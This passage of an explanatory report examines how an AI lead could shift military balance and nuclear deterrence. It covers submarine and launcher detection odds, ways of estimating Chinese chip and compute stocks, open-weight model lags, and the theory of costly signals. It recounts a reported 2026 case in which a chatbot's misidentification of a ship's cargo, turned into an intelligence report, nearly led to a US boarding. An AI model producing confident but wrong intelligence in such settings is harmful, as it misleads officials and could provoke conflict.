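AI could shorten some of that delay by making weapons cheaper to design and build. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, expects that by the mid-2030s it could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold. The evidence includes the accounts of two American rocket companies, which spend 28–48% of their budgets on research and development and another 21–22% on administration and sales. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of only two to three. A tenfold fall would also require cutting production costs by between two-thirds and four-fifths. Pimpale thinks AI could eliminate much of the production cost too, because the price of components includes a lot of hidden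 office work. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost a few thousand. But part of the difference pays for physical testing, which AI cannot replace with reasoning alone.

A lead in AI would increase military strength fastest where new software can run on existing equipment, as in cyberattacks and targeting. Fearon accepts that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. He expects it to favour the defender if both sides had it, because an attacker has to cross open ground. Cyberattacks could also make commanders more cautious, since neither side could be sure its own systems would work. The danger is greater if one side can clean up its own networks while crippling the other's. A lead of months could therefore matter in a local war, even if it never produced lasting superiority.

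### Whether rivals could catch up

Past technological leads have eroded. A RAND post introducing Sytsma's report, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives Britain's early dominance in machinery and America's in semiconductors as examples. It adds that in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek appeared to match leading American models at a fraction of the cost, despite export controls. But the post argues that a country can catch up in models without catching up in economic results, because it may have far fewer chips to run them on. Espionage could also close the gap in models, but a country that stole a recent model would still lack the leader's chips.

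Sytsma used simulations to test how well a follower could defend itself by interfering with the leader. The follower waited until the leader's income was five times its own, then slowed the leader's research and hardware expansion. Strong measures prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of cases without self-improving AI but in only 12% of cases with it. A follower that fears self-improvement therefore has reason to act early, even though that is when it knows least about whether its fear is justified.

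Catching up militarily is easier in one respect, because a rival does not need equally good AI to protect its nuclear forces. Those forces can protect even a much weaker state such as North Korea, a case that Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, discussed in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a podcast and careers organisation. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output, but little ability to coerce it on matters it cares about. Fearon's chapter compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can outbid the stronger one, so a richer and better-armed United States could still be unable to force China to give way over a vital interest.

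To escape the auction, the leader would have to destroy the rival's nuclear weapons before launch, block the order to fire, or shoot down the missiles in flight. The worry that a country could do this is older than today's AI. In 2017 the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press found that missiles had become far more accurate since the Cold War. Pimpale infers that much smaller warheads could now destroy an arsenal, killing perhaps tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which might make a leader less reluctant to order the attack. In 2018 Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of RAND warned that AI could upset nuclear deterrence by making governments fear for their retaliatory forces, even if the fear was unjustified.

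### Finding every submarine

Missile submarines are the hardest nuclear weapons to find. They can stay submerged for months in an ocean that covers tens of millions of square miles. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly listen for them, but modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide because they don't hear each other.

AI could help find submarines by combining clues that are too faint to be useful separately, such as sonar recordings, the small disturbance a steel hull causes in the Earth's magnetic field, and the slight wake a moving submarine sometimes leaves on the surface. Pimpale imagines a dense network of satellites, some using radar to detect wakes and others using lasers that could detect even a stationary submarine at depths of up to about 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine.

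Winter-Levy doubts this would work reliably. Most underwater drones have little endurance and cannot communicate over long distances without revealing their location. Sensors in a rival's home waters, where Russian and Chinese submarines usually stay, would be vulnerable to sabotage. A navy can also create decoys by playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Winter-Levy cites the researcher Tom Stefanick's assessment that missile submarines are likely to remain dependable for at least the next 20 years.

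Submarines have been temporarily vulnerable before. For part of the period from the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, a March 2026 article, suggests that AI-linked sensors in such passages could again give early warning of submarine movements. Even at its best, however, the US Navy could not have destroyed the whole Soviet submarine force at once.

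Destroying every submarine is much harder than destroying most of them. Suppose a rival has six at sea and an attacker has an independent 50% chance of destroying each. There is then a 98% chance that at least one survives (1 − 0.5⁶). If the attacker's chance against each submarine rises to 90%, there is still a 47% chance that at least one survives. To be 95% sure of destroying all six, the attacker would need a better than 99% chance against each. According to Winter-Levy, a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads.

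The calculation treats the outcomes of the six hunts as independent, but a sensing breakthrough would make them depend on the same technology. A radar that can pick out submarine wakes would probably perform similarly against all submarines built to the same design, so in the extreme case either all six survive or none does.

| Attacker's chance of destroying each submarine | At least one survives, if the six fates are independent | At least one survives, if all share the same fate |
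|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 50% |
| 90% | 47% | 10% |
| 99% | 6% | 1% |

Each submarine is equally likely to survive in both columns, but the force is much less secure when their fates are linked. A weaker link has a similar effect. Suppose that a new sensor has an even chance of working, and that the attacker destroys each submarine with probability 95% if it works and 5% if it does not. Each submarine still has an even chance of surviving overall, but the chance that at least one survives falls from 98% to 63%.

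Relying on one sensor to find all six submarines also makes the attacker's mistakes more serious, because a decoy or a quieter propeller that defeats the sensor could save them all. The attacker can test the sensor on its own submarines in peacetime, but it cannot easily count the foreign submarines that the sensor has missed.

### Trucks, interceptors and orders to fire

China and Russia also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks. AI is well suited to finding them, because the United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. China parades its launchers in public, which provides pictures for training the AI.

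The longer ago the attacker last saw the truck, the more ground it would need to bombard. At 60 kilometres an hour, a truck could be anywhere within 10 kilometres after ten minutes, an area of about 300 square kilometres. After thirty minutes, the area would be about 2,800 square kilometres. If AI cut the delay from thirty minutes to ten, the attacker would need to bombard only a ninth as much ground. But if the truck drove twice as fast, the area would be four times as large. Roads and terrain would limit where the truck could go, so the actual areas would be smaller.

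The defender can also cheaply hang nets over roads, build dummy launchers, and move launchers at night or under cloud. Having many launchers helps too, because an attacker with an independent 99% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers would still miss at least one 63% of the time. However, Pimpale would use the same radar satellites to look for trucks and submarines, so a breakthrough in radar could expose both at once. A state gains most from keeping different kinds of nuclear forces when no single sensor can find them all.

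Missile defence would let an attacker succeed with a less thorough strike. If the strike destroyed 95% of 300 warheads, 15 would remain, and a defence that stopped 80% of those would let three through. AI could help the defence predict a missile's path and tell warheads from decoys. But the defence would still have to track missiles moving at about 20 times the speed of sound and hit them within half an hour of launch. AI would also have to learn what decoys look like from tests that the rival could make misleading.

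Cost is a further obstacle to missile defence. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million. The tenfold saving that Pimpale expects from AI would only make the two equally expensive, and decoys would make defence more expensive than attack again. In Pimpale's example of a successful defence, the interceptor costs $100,000, which would require a hundredfold saving. A rival could also bypass the defence. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, and Fearon suggests that a desperate state might smuggle small nuclear weapons into the attacker's cities.

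An attack on command systems would aim to stop the order to retaliate from reaching the crews. Lalwani says the American system has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars and command posts, and that some countries' bunkers lie 700 metres underground. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to threaten such systems, and the hardest to assess. An intruder might have to stay inside a network for a long time, which risks discovery, and could not rehearse on the real target without appearing to start a war. Cutting communications might only delay retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the captain to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to help ensure a response if its leaders were dead.

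Geist takes the sceptical case furthest. In a 2023 book that Fearon cites, Geist argues that it may be impossible for any computer to combine all the sensor data needed for a perfect first strike. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far. Geist also expects AI to help the hiding side by producing better deceptions, and Lonergan quotes his description of AI as a "fog of war machine". The argument about deception is strongest when both sides have similar AI, because a much better system might detect a weaker rival's deceptions.

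### What would count as success

Specialists also disagree about whether a first strike must destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons to be useful. Winter-Levy describes a common academic view that destroying 90% of Russian or Chinese weapons would be nearly useless, since the rest could still devastate the United States. American policy has long valued limiting damage more than this view does. It treats losing two cities as very different from losing twenty, and a rival that knows this may take American threats more seriously. AI could therefore change how the United States and China bargain in a crisis well before it made a strike that destroyed every weapon possible.

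The risk would be greatest if AI improved faster than the threatened state could adapt. Filling the ocean with sensors or building a missile shield would take years, and everyone would see it. But software that found more in data the United States already collects could arrive suddenly, and China might not know. To strike first, American leaders would have to trust an untested system enough to launch hundreds of nuclear weapons on its advice. American leaders did not launch a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union in the late 1940s, when it had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Such caution makes a deliberate first strike unlikely, even with much better sensors. Fearon worries more about a severe crisis in which each side might fear that the other was about to fire.

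A government that doubts it could retaliate after a nuclear attack can add to the danger by trying to protect that ability. It might order its forces to fire as soon as they detect an attack, or let local commanders launch without approval from the capital. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that states confident in their ability to retaliate are less likely to use AI in risky ways in their nuclear systems.

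The belief that a lead in AI would be decisive can also affect policy before anyone has one. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each choose between a normal pace and a faster, less careful one. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. If both countries think the benefit of getting AGI first outweighs the added risk, both are likely to speed up, and they can get stuck at the faster pace even when both would be better off slowing down together. The model takes the size of that benefit as given, so an exaggerated estimate of it has the same effect as a correct one.

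Officials might react the same way. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants who thought AGI would favour whoever built it first recommended more aggressive responses. Those responses would have required the US government to bypass its usual procedures. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States instead make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces, so that it could cope if another country built AGI first.

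## Estimating a rival's AI and chip strength

A government usually has to judge how capable, and therefore how threatening, a rival's AI is without the rival's help. Outside analysts can trace the supply chain from chip factories to data centres and test the models the rival releases. Some of the rival's strength is hidden, including unreleased models, better training methods, smuggled chips and computers rented abroad. Debs and Monteiro's model of preventive war reduces this work to the probability of detecting a state that is arming, but in practice each kind of evidence has its own errors.

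### Counting chips

Analysts can estimate the upper limit of a rival's chip production from its lithography machines. ASML publishes its sales of these machines by region, and analysts know roughly how many silicon wafers each machine can process. Actual output also depends on yield, the share of chips that work, which manufacturers keep secret. A plant that processes 10,000 wafers a month, each with room for 60 large chips, would make 180,000 working chips a month at a 30% yield and 360,000 at 60%. The plant could also be using its machines to make phone chips rather than AI chips.

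A shortage of other components can limit a rival's chip output to less than its factories could otherwise support. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, puts Nvidia's supply of usable fast memory in 2026 at 73 times Huawei's. AI processors need this memory, so it limits how many finished chips Huawei can sell, however many processors its factories make.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a database that combines customs records with domestic production figures to estimate where the world's AI chips are. Customs records are good evidence of legal trade, but a chip may be used by a company from a different country than the one it entered. Smugglers also avoid or falsify the records.

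Analysts need a common unit to compare chips, usually the Nvidia H100, which dates from 2022. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* divides each chip's peak number of operations per second by the H100's. Huawei's Ascend 910C counts as about 0.76 H100s on this scale. Peak speed overstates the performance of a chip that spends much of its time waiting for data from memory or other chips.

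### Data centres from above

Satellite images help show where the chips have gone. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, a study for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) used them in a four-step analysis of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is probably among China's largest AI data centres.

1. They measured the cooling equipment, because almost all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat. One group of buildings had too little cooling for modern AI chips. Four other buildings had enough for 286 megawatts of computing equipment.
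2. They looked for signs of operation, such as water vapour above a cooling tower and colour distortions caused by moving fans. Three of the four buildings appeared to be running.
3. They inferred which chips were inside from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming four months between sale and use. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs.
4. They converted the total to 81,000 H100-equivalents.

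The 90% range runs from 36,000 to 141,000, a factor of almost four. The third step is the most prone to error because satellite images don't show the inside of a building. The same number of Nvidia's B300 chips would provide over three times as much compute as the 910Cs.

A site's power supply limits how many chips it can run, so it is a useful check on estimates. But a grid connection shows only how much power a site could use, and some of its buildings may be empty or full of ordinary servers. Power lines and roofs also don't show who is using the chips or for what. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* therefore treats satellite images as one of several tools for monitoring future AI agreements.

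### How much China makes and has

In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Epoch AI's Somala and Bye (2026) conclude that Huawei will produce about 25 times less compute than Nvidia in 2026. This is because they expect Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips, compared with roughly 6 million for Nvidia, and Huawei's newest chip has about a seventh of the throughput of Nvidia's B300.

The market-research firm IDC counts shipments instead. AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), an investor's summary of a Reuters report, gives IDC's count of 572,000 Huawei chips and 678,000 Nvidia chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026. Doubling Huawei's figure gives 1.14 million for the year, about a quarter less than Epoch AI's estimate. The two figures may still be compatible. Huawei's shipments had grown by 86% in a year, so the second half should be larger, and some chips made in 2026 won't ship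 until after the year ends.

Huawei's account differs from IDC's. *Head of Huawei* (ServerNews, 2026), a Russian trade report, relays a claim by Huawei's Eric Xu that the company's AI chips already outsell Nvidia's in China, though Huawei acknowledged that Nvidia's market share there was hard to establish. Xu may have been using figures from a later period than IDC, but Huawei also benefits if people believe it has overtaken Nvidia.

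An estimate of Huawei's output also leaves out a large part of China's. IDC counted about a million AI chips of the type that Huawei, Alibaba, Baidu and Cambricon make, and Huawei accounted for 56% of them.

Estimates also depend on which years are compared. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, even if Huawei increased its output a hundredfold by 2027, it would still produce less than half as much as Nvidia. That implies a starting level below 1/200 of Nvidia's, far lower than Epoch AI's figure of 1/25. Part of the difference probably comes from comparing Huawei's present output with Nvidia's larger future output.

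Estimates of China's total compute vary even more. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, expects Chinese AI companies to have the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s at the end of 2026, according to the Korean news report *46% of China's AI Computing Power Depends on Nvidia Chips* (Jeong, 2026). *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports a much lower figure from a Chinese conference of 788 exaflops (788 billion billion operations per second) in June 2025, or about 800,000 H100s. IDC projected 2,782 exaflops by 2028, or about 2.8 million H100s, which is still less than the Institute for Progress expects at the end of 2026.

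Much of the gap comes from what each count includes. The institute's total includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad (24%) and smuggled chips (22%), which an official Chinese count probably leaves out. Without them, its estimate falls to about 2.5 million. If growth is steady, IDC's projection implies about 1.4 million for the end of 2026. The projection is also a year old, and China may have built faster than IDC expected.

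Comparisons between the United States and China vary just as widely.

| What is compared | American lead |
|---|---|
| Power capacity of all data centres, end of 2026 (Everlyn and colleagues) | 2.3 times |
| Share of the world's AI compute, 2025 (Epoch AI, relayed by Tao) | About 5 times |
| Compute in the US against compute available to Chinese firms, 2027 (Rhodium Group) | 7 times with looser controls, 12 with strict enforcement |
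| SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, against Horinger (Cottier and Bye) | 14 times |
| Compute in chips made in 2026, Nvidia against Huawei (Somala and Bye) | 25 times |

*The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) maps more than 1,000 Chinese facilities and counts over 24 gigawatts of power in China and 56 in the United States. It also found that earlier published estimates for China differed by a factor of 15. China looks strongest when measured by power, because the figures include ordinary data centres and Chinese chips do less computing per watt. It looks weakest by chip output, which leaves out the chips that China imports or rents, while Nvidia's total includes chips sold outside the United States.

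The right measure of a rival's chip strength depends on the threat. To judge what Chinese companies could train next year, an analyst needs to estimate the compute available to them from every source. Domestic output matters more for judging how China would cope if a war or embargo cut off foreign supplies.

### Smuggled and rented compute

The institute's estimate implies that almost half of Chinese companies' compute comes through channels that outsiders can barely observe. According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, researchers have a reasonably good idea of how many physical chips China makes and acquires, but the paper's author knows of no cloud provider that tells the public or the US government how much compute its Chinese customers rent.

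Analysts have to rely on indirect signs, such as prices and leaks. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reported that the black-market price of a rack of B300 chips had risen to $2.8 million. A high price suggests scarcity, but it does not show how many racks were sold. Leaks can offer a closer view, but they need to be checked because a speaker may be wrong or may exaggerate, even in private. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* compares leaked remarks about DeepSeek's computers with technical papers and supply-chain data.

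A government can also fail to use the information it has, as happened with Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that the US Commerce Department was investigating on suspicion of supplying American AI compute to Chinese customers. According to reports relayed by Rhodium Group, the department paused the investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the department's export-control bureau, and delayed blacklisting the company for months although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others wanted it to act. The department blacklisted Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on 23 November 2026, after a scandal over Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's relationship with a Megaspeed executive. Customs records alone could not have revealed the problem, because chips in a Southeast Asian data centre count towards the host country's stock whoever uses them.

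A new American rule should fill some of the gap. Jeong reports that it now requires foreign data centres to get a licence before renting Chinese companies more compute than about 750 H100s provide. The applications will give Washington a record of large rentals, but only by operators that obey the rule.

### Testing the models

Outsiders can examine a rival's released models more closely than any other part of its AI. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the numbers that make up the model, so anyone with enough chips can run it.

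Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available proprietary model first matched each open-weight model's score on an index of AI capability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. It grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so the result depends on the measurement date.

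Other measurements give longer gaps. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports Mozilla's estimate of a four-month lag. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Epoch AI found a cybersecurity lag about twice as long as Raschka's figure. Epoch AI's measurement predates Kimi K3.1 Pro, which may explain part of the difference. But a general index can also hide a weakness in one field, and that field may matter more to a defence planner than the average.

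The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found a similar pattern in September 2025, when it compared DeepSeek's models with American ones. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than DeepSeek's best. That test is now more than a year old, and a difference in scores does not directly show how many months DeepSeek was behind.

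The choice of test can also create or remove an apparent gap. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against using one set of tests for models from different periods. If a test is too easy, every recent model gets nearly full marks and the laggards seem to have caught up. Models also look alike when a test is so hard that they all fail.

Even a well-chosen test measures only the released version of a model. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working cyberattacks before publishing it. Moonshot could have kept a more capable version for itself. Raschka similarly notes that developers may have reached the scores earlier with private models. The real gap between American and Chinese models is larger than the public one if American companies hold back their best models for longer, and smaller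 if Chinese companies do.

Training methods are even harder to observe, but analysts can compare a model's quality with the compute its developer seems to have. If the model is unexpectedly good, the developer might have better methods or more chips than analysts thought, or it might have trained the model on answers from someone else's. Extra chips would mean that analysts had missed part of the developer's supply, whereas a new method might spread to other companies within months.

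### The missile gap and DeepSeek

After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, American intelligence analysts forecast that the Soviets could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. American spy planes found little sign of such a force, but they had photographed only part of the country. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged fears of a large force by boasting about missile production. Without better evidence, analysts relied heavily on estimates of what Soviet factories could build.

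John F. Kennedy made the supposed "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 presidential election. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed much more of the Soviet Union, a new intelligence estimate put the number of Soviet launchers at 10 to 25. The number in operation was probably about four. Kennedy had already expanded America's missile programmes before the new estimate came out.

The analysts had confused what the Soviet Union could build with what it had built. Someone who estimates China's AI strength from the capacity of its chip plants could make the same mistake, especially if yields are low or memory chips are scarce.

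In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model comparable to one that OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day. Many Americans were surprised because they had assumed that export controls and high costs would keep China much further behind. Yet much of the evidence that China was closer had been public since December, when DeepSeek published R1's predecessor with a technical report.

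Some observers then overcorrected by treating the training cost in DeepSeek's December report, under $6 million, as the full cost of catching up. That figure covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. By Raschka's measure, R1 was 130 days behind at release, about twice the lag of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Cloutier and colleagues add that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas the best Chinese models of 2026 can do many of the same coding tasks as American ones.

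### A false alarm at sea

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military nearly acted on a false intelligence report. The report warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, CNN).

*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) relays an account from four anonymous sources. They said an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with intercepted signals and misidentified it. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which circulated through the military. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials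 looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found the error, and called off the operation. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the armed forces had no common rules for catching them, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. The journalist Sam Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, stresses that the chatbot was under direct human supervision. But the analyst accepted the chatbot's answer, and the mistake was caught only when other people went back to the evidence.

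In Debs and Monteiro's model, proof is always genuine, so this kind of error cannot occur. Real reports warrant more caution, particularly when they describe something rare.

Suppose one ship in 1,000 carries weapon components, and a method of analysis flags 90% of those ships and 1% of innocent ones. Out of 100,000 ships, it would flag 90 that carry components and 999 that do not, so a flagged ship would have only an 8% chance of carrying them. If a second method was equally accurate, made unrelated mistakes and flagged the same ship, the chance would rise to 89%. Rewriting the first result as a formal report would leave the chance at 8%, however convincing the report looked.

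If proof might be false, a government should multiply what an attack would save, E, by the probability that the proof is true before comparing it with the cost, C. In the earlier worked example, an attack is justified only if that probability is above 50%, so a government that mistook an 8% chance for certainty would attack when it should not. A commander might reasonably board a ship on weaker evidence, because boarding seems much less harmful than a war, but that judgement would be badly wrong if the boarding led to one.

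False alarms also weaken assurance, because a state that doesn't arm may be attacked anyway. In the version of the model where the two states split the savings from peace equally, detection had to work 60% of the time to keep the target from arming. If the deterrer also attacked one innocent target in five, the requirement would rise to 64%. In this example, the mistaken attacks themselves do more harm than the small increase in the requirement.

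AI could produce more false alarms even if its accuracy doesn't fall, because it lets analysts check more things. At a 1% error rate, checking 100 innocent ships produces about one false alarm, and checking 10,000 produces about 100. Officials would then have less time to examine each alarm, especially in a fast-moving crisis.

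## Showing strength and intent to a rival

A state that wants to deter a rival also wants the rival to know what it can do and what it would fight for. But the rival learns little from a promise to fight, because a government that would back down in a crisis has as much reason to make one as a government that would not. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, NATO repeated its promise to defend its members and also placed about 40,000 troops in eastern Europe under its own command. Its secretary general said that this was meant to leave Moscow no room for misunderstanding. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to introduce the theory of costly signals.

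A costly signal is an act that a bluffing state would find too expensive to copy. It need not cost an honest state anything.

### Four kinds of cost

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways a state can make a signal costly. It can sink costs, which means spending money upfront that it cannot recover whatever happens next. Or it can tie its hands, which means arranging to suffer later if it backs down, as when a leader makes a public promise that voters would punish him for breaking.

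Suppose a government is defending something worth 100 to it if it is resolved, but only 30 if it is not. If challenged, a resolved government would fight, with an expected payoff of 40, while an unresolved one would give way and get nothing. The rival will challenge either type unless it sees a convincing signal, which would stop it four times out of five. A convincing bluff would be worth 24 on average to the unresolved government (0.8 × 30), while the same signal would be worth 48 to the resolved one (0.8 × (100 − 40)). Only a resolved government would therefore send a signal with a sunk cost between 24 and 48.

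Tied hands work differently because a bluffer suffers the penalty for backing down only if the rival challenges it anyway, which happens one time in five. The penalty must therefore exceed 120 (24 ÷ 0.2) to make the bluff unattractive. The resolved government incurs no penalty, because it never backs down. But if war would leave the unresolved government only 50 worse off than giving way, it would rather fight than suffer the penalty. It can then send the signal and mean it, but one time in five it ends up in a war over something it would otherwise have conceded.

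Sawada and colleagues find that small penalties for backing down can also cause wars, because they encourage governments to bluff. A rival that suspects a bluff sometimes tests the government and discovers that it was serious. In their judgment, there is better evidence that leaders are penalized for backing down than that the penalties are usually large enough to commit them.

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, points out that Fearon's two kinds of cost differ in when the state pays and in whether payment depends on what it does later. That leaves two other combinations. A state pays installment costs in the future whatever it does, as with the upkeep of a foreign base. It pays reducible costs in advance but recovers some of the money or effort if it carries out its threat. Bomb shelters are an example, since they have little use in peacetime but save lives in a war. During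 the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, Soviet intelligence reported an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties, shortly before Khrushchev wrote to propose a settlement. Khrushchev had also just learned that American forces were on high alert, so it is impossible to isolate the effect of the hospital order.

The table applies the four mechanisms to an imaginary American effort to convince China that the United States would resist an attack on Taiwan.

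| Kind of cost | Possible signal | Could a bluffer copy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Using up expensive AI-guided drones in an exercise near Taiwan | Yes, if the drones cost less than a successful bluff is worth |
| Tied hands | A public promise to end all chip sales to China if it blockades Taiwan | Easily, if voters and allies would forgive a broken promise |
| Installment | A plan to keep drone crews on nearby islands for ten years | It could copy the announcement and cancel the plan later, but not the years of payment |
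| Reducible | A large reserve of chips to replace Taiwanese supplies during a war | Less easily, because it would be paying for a reserve it did not expect to need |

Unlike bomb shelters, the chip reserve would send an ambiguous signal. It would reduce the harm to the United States from a war over Taiwan, but also the harm from letting Taiwan fall, so Chinese leaders could take it as preparation for either.

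Quek tested the mechanisms on 1,707 American adults. Each read about a fictional country that threatened war over some territory, then rated from 0 to 6 how likely it was to carry out the threat. In the sunk-cost experiment, the average rating was 3.42 for no cost, 2.99 for a low cost and 4.27 for a high one. Tied hands and installment costs gave a similar pattern, in which a low cost was no more convincing than none. Only reducible costs made the threat more convincing at every step, with ratings of 3.11, 4.04 and 4.95. A low-cost signal may therefore be a waste of money. However, the participants were told exactly what each signal cost, which governments rarely know about each other's signals. The ratings for a threat that cost nothing also ranged from 3.11 to 4.45 across the four experiments, so the wording of the description alone made a large difference.

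Sawada and colleagues propose that a government commit itself to a rule linking its resolve to visible actions before it knows how much it will care about a future dispute. Rivals who know the rule can infer the government's resolve from its actions, so the actions need only be recognisable, not burdensome. If the government is usually resolved, the least burdensome rule has it do nothing when it is resolved and act when it is not. They suggest that laws or automated systems could enforce such a rule. However, an unresolved government would most want to break the rule just when a rival was relying on it.

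### Whether to hide a capability or show it

Showing strength, unlike showing resolve, gives a rival information it can use to counter that strength. In the 1960s the US Navy kept its success in tracking Soviet missile submarines secret, but a spy ring told the Soviets. They found countermeasures, and the Americans took years to recover even part of their ability to track the submarines. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) uses the case to explain the trade-off between hiding a capability, which prevents it from deterring, and revealing it, which may stop it from working.

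Green and Long suggest that governments deciding whether to reveal a capability ask how unique it is and how easily the rival could counter it. In the early 1980s the United States allegedly had a programme called CANOPY WING for disrupting Soviet military communications. Secrecy made sense because the programme was hard to replace and the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses fairly cheaply. In 1983, by contrast, Washington published intercepted Soviet radio messages to prove that Moscow was lying about how it had shot down a Korean airliner. The United States had other ways to listen, and changing the Soviet system would have been slow and expensive. Their longer study, *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), also concludes that in peacetime competition generally, states are more likely to reveal a capability that they could duplicate and that the rival may struggle to counter.

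By this test, a government should hide a new method of training AI models, since rivals could copy it within months of learning how it works. It loses much less by showing off a chip plant, which rivals cannot easily copy and satellites would find anyway.

A state can also show what a capability does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft were effective, and allegedly fed them false information about the technology. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter stealth. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recommends revealing an ability without its technical details, and adds that total secrecy prevents crews from practising realistically with a weapon. AI is well suited to partial disclosure because a developer can let outsiders use a model over the internet without publishing its weights, although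 a rival may still learn something by training its own model on the answers.

### Weapons that disclosure destroys

Cyber weapons are an extreme case of a capability that a state can lose by revealing it. *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) contrasts them with nuclear missiles, which the Soviet Union could parade through Red Square because seeing a missile does not help anyone stop it. A cyberattack usually depends on a flaw the victim has not noticed, and a threat detailed enough to convince the victim usually also lets them repair the flaw. Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but within weeks of its discovery engineers had patched the flaws it exploited.

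A vague threat avoids this problem, but a state with no such weapon could make the same threat. Gartzke and Lindsay allow some exceptions. A reputation for skill may discourage challenges in general, and some intrusions, such as devices hidden inside hardware, are too hard to remove quickly. Under a proposal from Harvard's Belfer Center, a state would deliberately reveal one cyber tactic, giving up its use, to make threats about the rest more believable.

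AI could mean that a state loses less when it discloses a software flaw to show a rival its strength. If the state has a model that can find new flaws every week, it can replace the one it disclosed, and the disclosure is evidence that it can find more. The advantage would shrink if defenders used similar models to find and repair the same flaws first.

The secrecy of cyber weapons is most dangerous when the target is a nuclear command system. An attacker that had secretly disabled part of the system would expect to win a confrontation. The victim, unaware of the damage, would keep making threats it could no longer carry out. Both sides would have reason to stand firm, and neither could correct the other's mistake without giving up an advantage. Gartzke and Lindsay consider an undetected attack worse than one the victim detects, because detecting it might persuade the victim to compromise.

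### When secrets expire quickly

Rapid obsolescence changes the choice between hiding and showing. The following reasoning is only an illustration, not a result from the literature. Suppose that a secret capability would stay useful for L months if nobody learned of it, and that its value in a possible war is w a month. If the state reveals it, the rival takes m months to find a countermeasure. Until then the capability keeps its value in war and also deters, which is worth a further d a month. When m is shorter than L, revealing gains dm and loses w(L − m), so it is the better choice if

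d/w > L/m − 1.

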